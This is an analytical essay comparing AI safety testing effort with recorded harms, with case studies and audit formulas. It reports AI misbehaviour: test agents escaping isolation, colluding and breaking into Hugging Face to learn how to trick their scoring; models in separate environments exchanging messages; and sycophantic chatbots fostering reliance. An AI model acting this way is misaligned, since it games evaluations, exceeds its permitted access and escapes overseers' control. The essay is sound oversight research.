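It is less clear whether developers ran the right tests. The attackers combined hacking software originally written for security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The NCSC said that they exploited no new weaknesses and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. But the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent. The agency had expected this, and its *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts more speed, scale and efficiency, with little change in what attackers want.

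A test of whether the newest model can break into a very well-defended system wouldn't measure any of that. A better test for this threat would give a cheap open model the same hacking software and measure how many poorly defended systems it could break into per day, and at what cost.

The harder tests may still be useful. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) appeared on 1 December. Two models had just solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). That result gives defenders some warning before such abilities reach cheaper models.

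The attacks don't confirm the experts' 21% estimate, because a marked rise in incidents is far less severe than a million deaths, and the NCSC put no figure on the losses. They also don't show that testing prevented anything, since nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without it. Cyberattacks are also only one case, which is easy to remember because the warning came true. A fair record would include every harm that developers tested for in advance, whether or not it occurred.

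### Biological misuse: many tests, little recorded harm

Biological weapons are the obvious case to weigh against that record. Most developers' safety frameworks prioritize them, and outside testers also give them a lot of attention. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of one testing company's results, covers 54 models on biological misuse and includes 54 results on chemical misuse, but it covers only 20 models on reward hacking, its test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Agent tests probably cost more, so the gap in effort may be smaller than the difference in model counts.

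Very little recorded harm is available to compare with this work, and the early evidence of danger was mixed. In a 2023 experiment described by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, chatbots provided detailed protocols and named DNA suppliers that were likely to overlook safety screening. A year later, US reviewers concluded that chatbots did not meaningfully increase the risk beyond that posed by information already online.

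That conclusion is out of date for current models. In 2025, both Anthropic and OpenAI added stronger safeguards to new models because they couldn't rule out that the models would give a novice meaningful help with such weapons.

Someone who thinks the field has overinvested in weapons testing could point out that an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, which a chatbot can't supply. They could add that in years of testing, researchers have found more capable models but no attacks, and that some of the specialists who design weapons tests could instead be working on fraud, which hurts people every day.

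The opposing view is that the testing works like insurance, which can be worth buying even if the house hasn't burned down. One engineered pandemic could do more damage than decades of fraud. The safeguards may also be part of the reason there have been no attacks, in which case the low burden is a sign of success, as it is with measles vaccination.

The insurance argument is a convincing reason to do some testing, but it doesn't establish how much. Even for insurance, a premium can be too high, and insurers know roughly how often houses burn down, while harms not yet seen have no such record. Unlike insurance, testing doesn't compensate anyone after a disaster. It helps only if someone acts on the results, for example by delaying a release or strengthening a safeguard. Another weapons test is hard to justify, even for a terrible weapon, if the developer would apply the same safeguards whatever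 the score.

### Putting unseen harm into an audit

Expected burden puts past and possible harms on the same scale:

expected burden = probability × severity

An auditor can add up the results for outcomes of different severity, as in the pandemic estimates. A harm that is already happening has a probability close to 1, so its expected burden is roughly its current burden. A harm nobody has seen can still have a large expected burden if it would be severe enough.

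In a made-up example, fraud with AI will certainly cost $50 billion over five years. A biological attack with AI would kill a million people, which comes to $10 trillion at $10 million per death. Testers split their effort equally between the two. The result depends almost entirely on the probability of the attack:

| Probability of an attack in five years | Expected burden of an attack | Share of total expected burden | Effort-to-burden ratio for biological testing |
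|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $1 billion | 2% | 25.5 |
| 0.1% | $10 billion | 17% | 3 |
| 1% | $100 billion | 67% | 0.75 |
| 10% | $1 trillion | 95% | 0.5 |

Biological testing gets about 25 times its proportional share if the forecast is 0.01%, but too little if the forecast is 1%. Serious forecasters could disagree by that much, and incident records can't yet show who is right.

Severity can be just as uncertain. If an auditor took the experts' 21% for weapons and cyberattacks and assumed a loss of $100 billion, the expected burden would be $21 billion. If the auditor assumed a million deaths instead, it would be $2.1 trillion. Both outcomes fit the study's definition of a catastrophe, so an auditor can't simply put its percentages into this formula.

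Multiplying by severity also favors whoever imagines the worst disaster. If a failure could kill a billion people, even a one-in-a-million chance of it means an expected toll of 1,000 deaths. An auditor should therefore ask for a plausible account of how the harm would happen, with evidence for at least some of the steps, before giving the harm a number.

It also helps to keep recorded and expected harm in separate columns and to calculate the probability at which the verdict would change. In the example, equal effort is proportional when an attack has an expected burden of $50 billion, which requires a probability of 0.5%. Forecasters can use this threshold without agreeing on an exact probability. If one says 2% and another says 10%, both estimates are above 0.5%, so both forecasters should conclude that biological testing isn't getting more than its share.

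Proportional effort is only a starting point, because some harms are easier for testers to help prevent. A benchmark can measure whether a model knows how to make a toxin, but it can't do much about the concentration of economic power. The MIT study's two scenarios give a hint of this difference, with mitigations cutting the estimated chance of catastrophe by about 10 percentage points for dangerous capabilities and 5 for environmental harm. But Saeri and colleagues left "pragmatic mitigations" largely undefined, and they note that risks with higher ratings had further to fall. They also didn't ask how much testing would contribute.

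Tests can also reduce the uncertainty that makes these estimates so unstable. If skilled testers try hard to get dangerous help from a model and fail, a probability near the top of the table becomes more plausible for that model. If a novice succeeds with the model's help, the lower rows become more plausible. The first good test of a poorly understood risk may therefore be far more valuable than that risk's share of recorded harm would suggest, though a tenth similar test of the same model will usually add much less.

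## Harms that the tests did not look for

Developers tested for hacking before AI-aided attacks became common. For some other harms, they added or improved tests only after users, journalists or outside researchers reported the problem. Four cases from 2025 and 2026 show different ways this can happen. They involve emotional reliance on chatbots, sexualised images of real people, wrong answers about voting, and a break-in that AI agents carried out during a test.

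### People who came to rely on ChatGPT

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, but withdrew the update within days because the new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and researchers elsewhere had already built tests that detected it in language models. But OpenAI admitted, in a statement quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, that it "didn't have specific deployment evaluations tracking sycophancy". OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* lists maths and coding among the subjects of the company's automated tests. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt slightly off", but they had no test score to support their concern.

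Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders received a wave of strange emails in March 2025. The senders said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. These emails came before the April update, so the update can't have been the only cause of such conversations.

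In 2024 OpenAI gave outside testers early access to a more humanlike voice for ChatGPT, and some told the chatbot "I'll miss you" when the testing ended. OpenAI had never studied users' emotional attachment, so its researchers joined a team at MIT to survey more than 4,000 users and follow 981 people for a month. The voice made no difference, but the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. That doesn't prove that heavy use harmed them, because lonely people may use a chatbot more.

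The researchers suggested prompting people to take a break during very long sessions. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed, and the company adopted the idea only months later, after reports of severe effects on some users. A better test might have persuaded those colleagues, but someone would still have had to act on the result.

OpenAI first published rates in October 2025, in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It also scored the old and new versions of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations of each kind:

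| Possible sign in a conversation | Share of weekly users | Good responses, old GPT-5 | Good responses, new GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 27% | 92% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 77% | 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 50% | 97% |

These are small percentages of a very large number. For every 100 million people who use ChatGPT in a week, 0.15% is 150,000.

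The old model did best in conversations about suicide, the only one of the three topics already in OpenAI's standard safety tests. OpenAI added emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies to those tests when it published the rates. We would expect this pattern if developers improve what they measure, though the three sets of conversations may not be equally hard. Clinicians also judged the new model's answers and found 39% to 52% fewer bad ones than from GPT-4o. They agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so their standard is somewhat uncertain.

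Having a standard test for emotional reliance didn't end the problem. In OpenAI's later study of deployment simulation, GPT-5.4 encouraged such reliance more than twice as often as the previous model.

Conversation length was another weakness. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* had already said that its safeguards could fall short in long conversations, and in October the company reported a new test built from long, difficult ones. OpenAI has since written that signs of danger can be subtle and spread across many messages. Most safety benchmarks use single exchanges, so they can't detect such signs. A later update from OpenAI describes further tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health, and reports that a court had coordinated mental health cases involving ChatGPT into one proceeding in California.

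Anthropic reports how Claude performs on tests about suicide, self-harm and sycophancy. It has also measured sycophancy in real conversations where people asked for personal guidance. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, according to results quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. The average therefore understates sycophancy in the conversations where a person may most need someone to disagree.

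More outside testing is coming. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* announces $5 million in grants for independent research and asks applicants to count needless refusals as well as harmful answers. Otherwise, a chatbot that ends every sad conversation could get a perfect score. In August 2026, Transluce, a non-profit research lab, published its own test of how chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that the chatbots are improving. OpenAI called the results "encouraging progress", and Anthropic said such reports show where its safeguards work and where they can improve. Transluce plans to release its tools for others to use.

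### Sexualised images of real people

In late December 2025, xAI updated its chatbot Grok, and people used it to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) cites an estimate of 6,700 such images an hour, or about 160,000 a day if that rate held. The AI Incident Database merges reports of the same event, so all of these images could appear there as a single incident.

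The danger was easy to foresee because, even excluding Grok, deepfake video incidents since 2023 outnumbered those involving self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation combined. Testers also put a lot of effort into sexual content, but asking a chatbot for an explicit story doesn't show whether it will make a sexual image from a photograph of a real person.

Booth doesn't report what xAI tested before the update. The company may never have tried editing photographs of real people, or it may have known the risk and released the feature anyway. A new benchmark would help only in the first case.

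Grok posted many of the images publicly on X, where anyone could count them. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked the chatbot, and Britain's media regulator opened an investigation. xAI then limited image generation to paying subscribers and said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. Limiting access reduces exposure without making the model more likely to refuse. Blocking the edits should reduce the failure rate, and outsiders could test whether it does.

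Governments responded mainly with law. An EU ban on apps that create such images has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban probably gives developers a stronger reason to test for the harm before release. But Booth notes that more than a third of incidents since 2023 involve an unknown AI developer. In those cases, nobody can tell whose tests should have caught the problem.

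### Wrong answers about voting

Public tests of this harm existed more than two years before the November 2026 US elections. In Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, expert testers judged about half of the answers from leading AI models inaccurate. Meta's Llama 2 answered that Californians could vote by text message, which no state allows. In Nevada, people can register on Election Day, but four of the five chatbots answered that registration closed weeks earlier, according to PBS's *Chatbot info on U.S. elections is inaccurate, misleading*. Meta objected that the test didn't match the product people use.

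In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reported several tests of its own. None of the published scores measured whether Claude's answers were right. Two months later, researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a non-profit that studies disinformation, tested that directly. de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, asked six models about voting in ten states. Both groups tested Claude Sonnet 4.6:

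| What the test measured in Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Who tested it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Declining harmful election requests and helping with legitimate ones | Anthropic | 99.8% |
| Treating different political views evenly | Anthropic | 96% |
| Searching the web when someone asks about the midterms | Anthropic | 95% |
| Resisting simulated influence operations | Anthropic | 90% |
| Giving accurate and complete answers about voting, in English | de la Fuente and colleagues | 64% |

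Anthropic took the web-search result to mean that users were "consistently routed to up-to-date information", but a model can search and still leave out the deadline.

The 64% reflects strict scoring, since an answer failed if it omitted a step that a voter needed. The researchers also chose states with recent rule changes or disputes, and asked each question only once. They used Claude through the developer interface, which may lack some of the consumer product's safeguards. For example, a banner on Claude's website directs people with voting questions to a non-partisan guide.

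Across all six models, 29% of the English answers to ordinary questions, such as those about deadlines and identity documents, were incomplete, outdated or wrong, and 12% were outdated or wrong. Two answers from Meta's Muse Spark gave the wrong date for Election Day. The models did much better on political misinformation, which is the more widely known danger. When the researchers asked leading questions based on false claims, such as rumours about voting by non-citizens, no model endorsed the false claim more than 4% of the time.

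De la Fuente and colleagues found that accuracy varied widely between the models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash gave accurate and complete English answers 89% and 84% of the time, while the other four models scored between 61% and 66%. The researchers had to question Muse Spark by hand in Meta's chatbot, so its score isn't directly comparable with the others.

Meta's objection from 2024 could still apply to the other five models, which the researchers accessed through developer interfaces. A developer could settle this by testing its own consumer product with the same questions and publishing the answers.

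Other figures depend on what the researchers asked and what they counted. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports factual errors in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and Google's AI, when asked common voter questions, directed people to their state's official election website less than half the time. None of these tests measured how many people missed a vote because of a chatbot. But outsiders found these faults by testing before the election, instead of waiting for voters to complain.

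### A break-in that began as a test

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and many of the agents given them began looking for ways to cheat. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the scoring worked so that they could trick it.

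The agents achieved things together that none could have achieved alone. Some even risked failing their own task to gather information for the group.

A hacking score shows how many tasks an agent can complete, but it doesn't measure what hundreds of agents might do together or how the test itself could harm an outside company. An earlier benchmark had shown that agents in a group can start to follow one another, which was an early sign of the first problem. The second problem involves no user, and one of the models was internal to OpenAI, so an auditor who compared testing only with public use would have given this risk no weight.

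According to Arkolith's *OpenAI Models Put AI Security Controls on Trial*, the victim, Hugging Face, was first to announce the break-in, on 16 July, five days before OpenAI said that its models were responsible. The companies may not have noticed the break-in in that order.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the guardrails in the company's products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. This suggests that OpenAI had been monitoring its products more closely than its research. The report lists plans for regular security tests of the company's research systems, more monitoring of agents' reasoning and further alignment audits.

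In August OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had also seen its models go beyond the boundaries of a test. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes further cases, the earliest from October 2025. In one, models in supposedly separate training environments exchanged requests and answers through an internal system. OpenAI's Kai Chen blamed both the company's security controls and its models' capabilities, which had grown faster than the company expected.

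OpenAI now lets any employee flag a suspected incident and promises to publish the simplest cases within six business days. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* argues that the law should also cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use, because California officials said the break-in fell below the state's reporting threshold.

### Children, other languages and smaller elections

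A test can cover the right harm but leave out the people who suffer it. In *Child Safety in Generative AI*, Kong (2026) tries to fix this for children by building tests from real incidents. Kong listed risks from five guidelines by psychologists and child-safety groups, then searched two incident databases for anything the guidelines had missed. Most of the 90 relevant incidents fitted categories already in the guidelines.

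Kong then took 13 incidents related to education and had a language model write five harmful prompts for each, such as a request for help cheating on a maths test. She added 65 harmless prompts and gave all 130 to three versions of Llama Guard, Meta's software for screening messages to and from chatbots. The three versions caught only 48% to 51% of the harmful prompts. Their overall accuracy was 67% to 72%, which implies that they passed roughly nine in ten of the harmless prompts.

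This is weak evidence that the software fails to protect children. More than half of the harmful prompts concerned cheating, which a general safety filter may not be meant to block. The prompts also came from a small language model rather than children, and the test doesn't yet cover mental health, sexual exploitation or relationships with chatbots. The method is still promising because it can quickly turn a new incident into test questions. Teachers and other specialists would need to check which questions describe real harm, as Kong recommends.

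Language gaps are better documented. de la Fuente and colleagues asked the same voting questions in English and Spanish:

| Accurate and complete answers | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| All six models | 71% | 55% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64% | 40% |
| Muse Spark | 61% | 38% |

Outdated or wrong answers rose from 12% to 18%. But the models rejected false claims about as often in Spanish as in English, so a developer that tested only for misinformation would have found almost no difference between the two languages.

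The differences between models are harder to explain. DeepSeek, from the Chinese company of the same name, relied on past elections in 20% of its English answers, more than any other model. The company may have tested less for American elections, but the study can't establish that.

Smaller elections may get less attention too. The think tank Demos asked AI services about three Scottish constituencies and got misinformation in response to 34% of its questions, according to Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact check*. The answers included invented scandals and a false claim that voters needed identification. The newsletter suggests that companies gave Scotland a low priority, which is plausible but unproven. Testing can narrow such gaps. AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* reports that its research substantially improved the safeguards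 of Microsoft's Copilot chatbot against election misinformation in German, though a lack of data access limited its work on other chatbots.

### Why the tests missed them

The misses have four main causes, and each calls for a different remedy:

| Cause | Example | What might have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| No category for the harm | Sycophancy in the GPT-4o update | A sycophancy score that could delay a release |
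| Wrong setting | Mental distress that shows only over a long conversation | Tests with many messages |
| Wrong population | Spanish-speaking voters | The same questions in each language, with separate scores |
| Harm outside the model's outputs | The break-in at Hugging Face | Security tests of the test environment, and tests of agents in groups |

Some cases fit more than one row. Grok's images may belong under "wrong setting" if xAI tested for sexual content but not for edits to photographs. The English voting errors mostly belong in the first row, because Anthropic's published tests had no category for accuracy.

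Someone had usually already thought of the harms labeled "no category". Outsiders had tested for sycophancy and voting errors well before developers published comparable results. Calculator hacking comes closer to a real surprise. A developer could therefore close many gaps fairly easily by running tests that other people have already written, before it tries to imagine new failures.

Counting benchmarks by category would reveal only the first cause, because a set of one-message questions about suicide still counts as coverage of suicide.

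These cases can show how testing fails but not how often, because all of them are failures. Suppose one developer's tests catch 95 of 100 serious faults before release, and another's catch 5 of 10. Both developers miss five faults, so they could look equally careless in the news. Hindsight also makes the missing test seem more obvious than it was, since a test for emotional reliance was one of hundreds that OpenAI could have run before release.

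Better evidence would come from faults that developers found and fixed before release, but developers seldom describe these in detail. Comparing a model with and without its protections also helps. Anthropic did this when it tested whether its models could run an influence campaign without human help. The latest models refused nearly every task with safeguards and training in place, but two models completed more than half of the tasks without the safeguards. The difference is a rough measure of what the safeguards can stop, though nobody knows how many people would have tried to run such a campaign.

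## A worked audit of testing against harm

An audit needs a column for harm and a column for testing, both sorted into the same categories. The seven domains of MIT's incident tracker are a reasonable choice because the tracker already counts incidents by domain and experts have rated risks under the same headings. The testing column is harder to fill in because the published counts of evaluations use other categories. Yu and colleagues sorted benchmarks by how well known the failure already was, and Emmerson and colleagues used MIT's categories only as a step in mapping evaluations to the EU's four large-scale risks.

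The number of risks in a catalogue doesn't measure testing effort, because adding a risk takes a sentence while testing for it can take months. In *The AI risk repository* (2024), the source of the seven domains, 19% of the risks collected from earlier work are socioeconomic or environmental. That domain has 1.6% of the tracker's incidents, so its share of risks is about 12 times its share of incidents, but this ratio doesn't compare testing with harm. Counts of laws and policies have the same weakness. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) goes beyond counting and grades each document's coverage of a risk as absent, minimal or good. An auditor could grade tests in the same way.

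The testing shares below are therefore invented. They describe an imaginary developer that records how its staff divide their testing time. The incident counts are real and come from the June 2026 data that Giudici and colleagues used.

| Domain | Incidents | Share of incidents | Invented share of testing | Effort-to-burden ratio | Log of ratio (base 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors | 567 | 37.9% | 45% | 1.19 | +0.25 |
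| System failures | 314 | 21.0% | 25% | 1.19 | +0.25 |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 243 | 16.2% | 12% | 0.74 | −0.43 |
| Misinformation | 196 | 13.1% | 4% | 0.31 | −1.71 |
| Privacy and security | 112 | 7.5% | 10% | 1.34 | +0.42 |
| Human-computer interaction | 42 | 2.8% | 3% | 1.07 | +0.10 |
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 24 | 1.6% | 1% | 0.62 | −0.68 |

### Reading the ratios

The base-2 log is +1 for a domain with twice its proportional share and −1 for one with half its share.

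Misinformation is the furthest from proportional, with less than a third of its proportional share of testing (a log of −1.71). Privacy and security has the largest surplus, at about a third more than its share. Malicious actors and system failures each get about a fifth more, and discrimination gets about a quarter less. Human-computer interaction is close to proportional.

Socioeconomic harm has the second-lowest ratio, but its shortfall is only 0.6 percentage points. Malicious actors have a milder ratio and a surplus of more than 7 points. Ratios can make a small domain look alarming, so an auditor also needs a figure for the whole portfolio. The mismatch index provides one:

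mismatch = ½ × the sum of |testing share − burden share| over all domains

The vertical bars mean the sign of each difference doesn't matter. Halving the sum avoids counting the same effort twice, once where there is too much and again where there is too little. For the imaginary developer, the index is 13.9%. If its staff spend 1,000 days on testing, they would have to move 139 of those days to other domains to match the incident counts exactly. An index of 0% means a perfect match, and 100% means all the testing went to domains with no recorded harm.

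The small domains also have the least certain ratios. If the incidents were a random sample, the 95% range for human-computer interaction would be 2.1% to 3.8% of all incidents. That gives a ratio between 0.8 and 1.4, so the developer could be testing this domain too little or too much. For misinformation, the ratio would be between 0.27 and 0.35.

These ranges are too narrow because the incidents aren't a random sample, and a different set can give different shares. The tracker's data has 2.3 times as many incidents under malicious actors as under discrimination and toxicity. The ratio is 1.3 (283 incidents to 219) in a smaller set on the AI Incident Database's own site, sorted with the same taxonomy.

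### Changing the measure of harm

The next step is to weight each domain by severity. The tracker's published severity scores are for kinds of harm, such as financial or physical, not for the seven domains, so the weights here are invented too. An average incident has a weight of 1 for discrimination, misinformation and privacy each, 2 for socioeconomic harm, 3 for malicious actors, 4 for system failures and 8 for human-computer interaction.

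The order has some basis. System failures include machines that injure workers, and reliance on a chatbot can end in suicide. The MIT AI Risk Initiative also reports that malicious actors account for a growing share of the incidents that cause moderate or severe harm of several kinds. But the data don't establish that the weights should be 3 and 4 instead of 4 and 3.

*RiskNet* offers a second measure of real incidents. Its six most common types of risk make up about 76% of its incidents. They include both types in the privacy and security domain, security holes at 9.09% and privacy at 5.92%, so that domain's total is 15%, twice its share in the tracker. The misinformation and malicious actors domains each have one type outside the top six. That type can't be more common than the sixth, so each domain's total must fall within a narrow range.

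Expert opinion is harder to turn into shares. Saeri and colleagues asked about 24 risks, with two to six in each domain. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists the risks in each domain. If an auditor added up the ratings and every risk had the same one, socioeconomic harm would get 25% of the total and misinformation 8%, only because the first has six risks and the second has two. Ranking each domain by its highest-rated risk is safer.

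The table gives the same invented testing shares, compared with each measure:

| Domain | Ratio, incident count | Ratio, invented severity weights | Ratio, *RiskNet* | Rank by experts' severity ratings | Rank by invented testing share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors | 1.19 | 1.03 | 1.3 to 1.5 | Joint 1st | 1st |
| System failures | 1.19 | 0.77 | Unclear | Joint 1st | 2nd |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 0.74 | 1.92 | Unclear | Below 4th | 3rd |
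| Misinformation | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 4th | 5th |
| Privacy and security | 1.34 | 3.48 | 0.67 | Below 4th | 4th |
| Human-computer interaction | 1.07 | 0.35 | Unclear | Below 4th | 6th |
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 0.62 | 0.81 | Unclear | Joint 1st | 7th |

If the auditor treats any ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 as roughly proportional, most verdicts depend on which measure is used. Discrimination goes from too little testing to too much when incidents are weighted by severity. Privacy goes from too much to too little when the auditor uses *RiskNet*. Testing of human-computer interaction is roughly proportional by incident count, but it is only about a third of its proportional share if the incidents are as severe as the invented weights assume.

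With the severity weights, the mismatch index is 14.2%, almost the same as before, even though three domains have moved from one side of 1 to the other. The index alone does not show these changes, so an auditor who published only that figure would seem to have confirmed the first result.

The shortfall in testing for misinformation is the only finding that holds under every measure, and it only barely holds with severity weights. Misinformation would get exactly its proportional share of testing if its average incident did about 28% as much harm as the average incident in the other categories. With the invented weights, the figure is 35%. Someone who thinks most false answers are trivial could reasonably choose a lower figure, but they would have to defend a specific number.

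The experts' answers weakly support the same verdict. Their severity ratings put misinformation above discrimination and privacy, while the imaginary developer puts it below both. The highest-rated misinformation risk scored only slightly below the top risks. When all the experts named their main concerns, 21.6% chose the loss of a shared reality, which is also in the misinformation domain. No risk from discrimination, privacy or human-computer interaction was in the top five for either severity or main concerns.

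The experts' ranking and the incident records differ most on socioeconomic harm. The developer's shortfall there is 0.6 points by incident count, but it may be the worst gap in the portfolio by the experts' ranking, though more testing might not fix it.

### Changing the list

The choice of categories affects the result as much as the choice of harm measure does. Suppose the developer removes the misinformation domain from the audit, arguing that misinformation comes mostly from the websites its chatbot searches. The shares of the remaining six domains must still add up to 100%, so each of their ratios falls by about 9%. The mismatch index roughly halves, from 13.9% to 7.1%, although the developer has run no extra tests.

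Removing a domain that gets more than its share can have the opposite effect. Removing the malicious actors domain raises the index to 18.8% and moves the ratio for discrimination from 0.74 to 0.84, which is within the range that counts as roughly proportional. Removing a domain multiplies all the remaining ratios by the same number, so their order never changes. Rankings are therefore more reliable than labels such as "roughly proportional" when people disagree about which risks belong on the list.

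Splitting a domain can do more damage. Frauds, scams and targeted attacks make up most recent incidents involving malicious actors, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. Applying the earlier proportion, 329 of 426, to the 567 incidents, and splitting the invented 45% of testing into 5% for fraud and 40% for everything else, gives:

| Category | Share of incidents | Invented share of testing | Effort-to-burden ratio |
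|---|---|---|---|
| All malicious actors | 37.9% | 45% | 1.19 |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 29.2% | 5% | 0.17 |
| Weapons, cyberattacks, disinformation and surveillance | 8.6% | 40% | 4.64 |

A domain that looked slightly over-tested contains the worst shortfall in the audit. The mismatch index rises from 13.9% to 38.1%. Splitting a category cannot lower the index, because a surplus in one part can no longer cancel a shortfall in the other. Auditors who use different category lists therefore can't compare their totals, and a developer that wants a low figure has a reason to prefer broad categories.

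The 5% is invented, but such a gap is plausible. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) compared the risks that developers report with 869 cases from the AI Incident Database. It found that developers and researchers pay little attention to fraud and manipulation, according to a summary by Allmendinger and colleagues.

The system-failure domain could hide a similar gap. Nearly all its recorded incidents involve systems that weren't capable or reliable enough, but the risk experts rate highest is a model with dangerous capabilities. A developer could spend its whole system-failure budget on testing for dangerous capabilities and appear to cover failures of capability and reliability too.

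Real audits are also sensitive to how finely risks are categorized. When Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with company filings, half involved a type of risk that the company did not disclose before or after the incident. That figure used MIT's 24 risk types. It fell to 42% with the seven broader domains, and to 26% when disclosing any AI harm counted as a match. The researchers chose the finer list because broad categories can group harms that companies treat quite differently, such as a chatbot's wrong answer and damage to the news media.

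There is also no perfect level of detail. With hundreds of categories, most would have no incidents or no tests, and the index would be high for almost any developer. A sensible rule is to split a domain when its parts need different tests. Fraud and bioweapons clearly need different tests, but the same tests would probably work for two kinds of investment scam.

### Is proportional testing the right target?

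Saeri and colleagues cite ISO 31000, an international risk management standard, as advising organisations to put effort into reducing each risk in proportion to its expected harm. But the value of another test depends on what the tester already knows.

A forum post, *Which AI Safety Benchmark Do We Need Most in 2025?*, takes this into account by multiplying expected severity by the weakness of existing tests. For autonomous weapons, it assumes an 80% probability and a severity of 20, for an expected severity of 16. It rates existing benchmarks at 3 out of 10, a shortfall of 7, so the need for a new benchmark is 16 × 7 = 112. The figures are guesses, and the method assumes that a better benchmark is possible. But it avoids recommending more tests for a risk that existing ones already measure well.

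Survey statisticians have a more exact answer for one of testing's jobs, which is to estimate the total harm a system causes in ordinary use. They divide the population into groups, sample each group separately and add up the results. Jerzy Neyman worked out in the 1930s how large each sample should be to make the total as accurate as possible. Applied to AI, with each use of a system as a group, Neyman allocation is:

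tests for a use ∝ traffic share × severity × spread of outcomes

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to". Traffic share is the use's share of all conversations, and severity is the harm from one failure. The spread is the standard deviation of the pass-or-fail results:

spread = √(failure rate × (1 − failure rate))

The spread is zero if the system always passes or always fails, because every test would then have the same result as the first. It is largest at a failure rate of 50%.

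The reasoning behind the formula is fairly simple. Each use adds some uncertainty to the estimated total, measured by its variance:

variance from a use = (traffic share × severity × spread)² ÷ number of tests

Each extra test of a use reduces this variance by less than the one before it. An evaluator should therefore move tests from uses where the last test helped least to uses where another would help most, until the gains are equal. This happens when the number of tests for each use is proportional to the quantity in brackets.

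Suppose 90% of a chatbot's conversations are about everyday writing, where a failure has a severity of 1, and 0.1% are with people in a crisis, where the severity is 1,000. Both uses fail 1% of the time, so the spread is the same and cancels out. Multiplying each use's share of conversations by its severity gives 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for writing and 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 for crisis conversations. Out of 1,900 tests, 900 should therefore go to writing and 1,000 to crisis conversations, even though writing has 900 times as much traffic.

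If the evaluator chose the 1,900 tests by traffic alone, only about 2 would involve a crisis. The typical error in the estimate of total harm from these two uses would be about 370% of the true figure, compared with 23% under Neyman allocation. Nearly all of that error comes from estimating a severe harm from two conversations.

Neyman allocation and testing in proportion to expected harm divide tests the same way when failure rates are equal, but not when they differ. Suppose two uses have the same traffic and severity, but one fails 1% of the time and the other 0.01%. The first causes 100 times as much harm, so proportional testing gives it 100 times as many tests. Neyman allocation gives it only about 10 times as many, because the standard deviation for a rare failure is roughly proportional to the square root of its rate.

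This can overturn even the verdict on misinformation. If misinformation failures happened in 1% of the relevant conversations and malicious-use failures in 0.01%, and incident shares accurately measured harm, Neyman allocation would give malicious actors about 29 times as many tests as misinformation. The imaginary developer gives them about 11 times as much staff time. If all its tests take the same amount of time, it tests misinformation too much relative to malicious use, rather than too little. These failure rates are invented, but a verdict can hold under several measures of harm and still be wrong for a different target.

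### What Neyman allocation assumes

The weakest assumption is probably that severity is known in advance. Bengio and colleagues report a lack of evidence on how to measure the severity and prevalence of emerging risks. If a failure in a crisis conversation has a severity of 100 rather than 1,000, those conversations should get 190 of the 1,900 tests rather than 1,000. The formula also assumes that all failures within a use are similarly severe. If a few are far worse than the rest, the spread is larger than the formula suggests and the use needs more tests.

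The evaluator also needs to know the failure rates, which the tests are supposed to measure. The usual solution is to run a small pilot, estimate the spread from it and then allocate the remaining tests. A pilot that finds no failures doesn't justify setting the spread to zero. The evaluator could instead use the highest failure rate that the pilot can't rule out, or set a minimum number of tests for every severe use.

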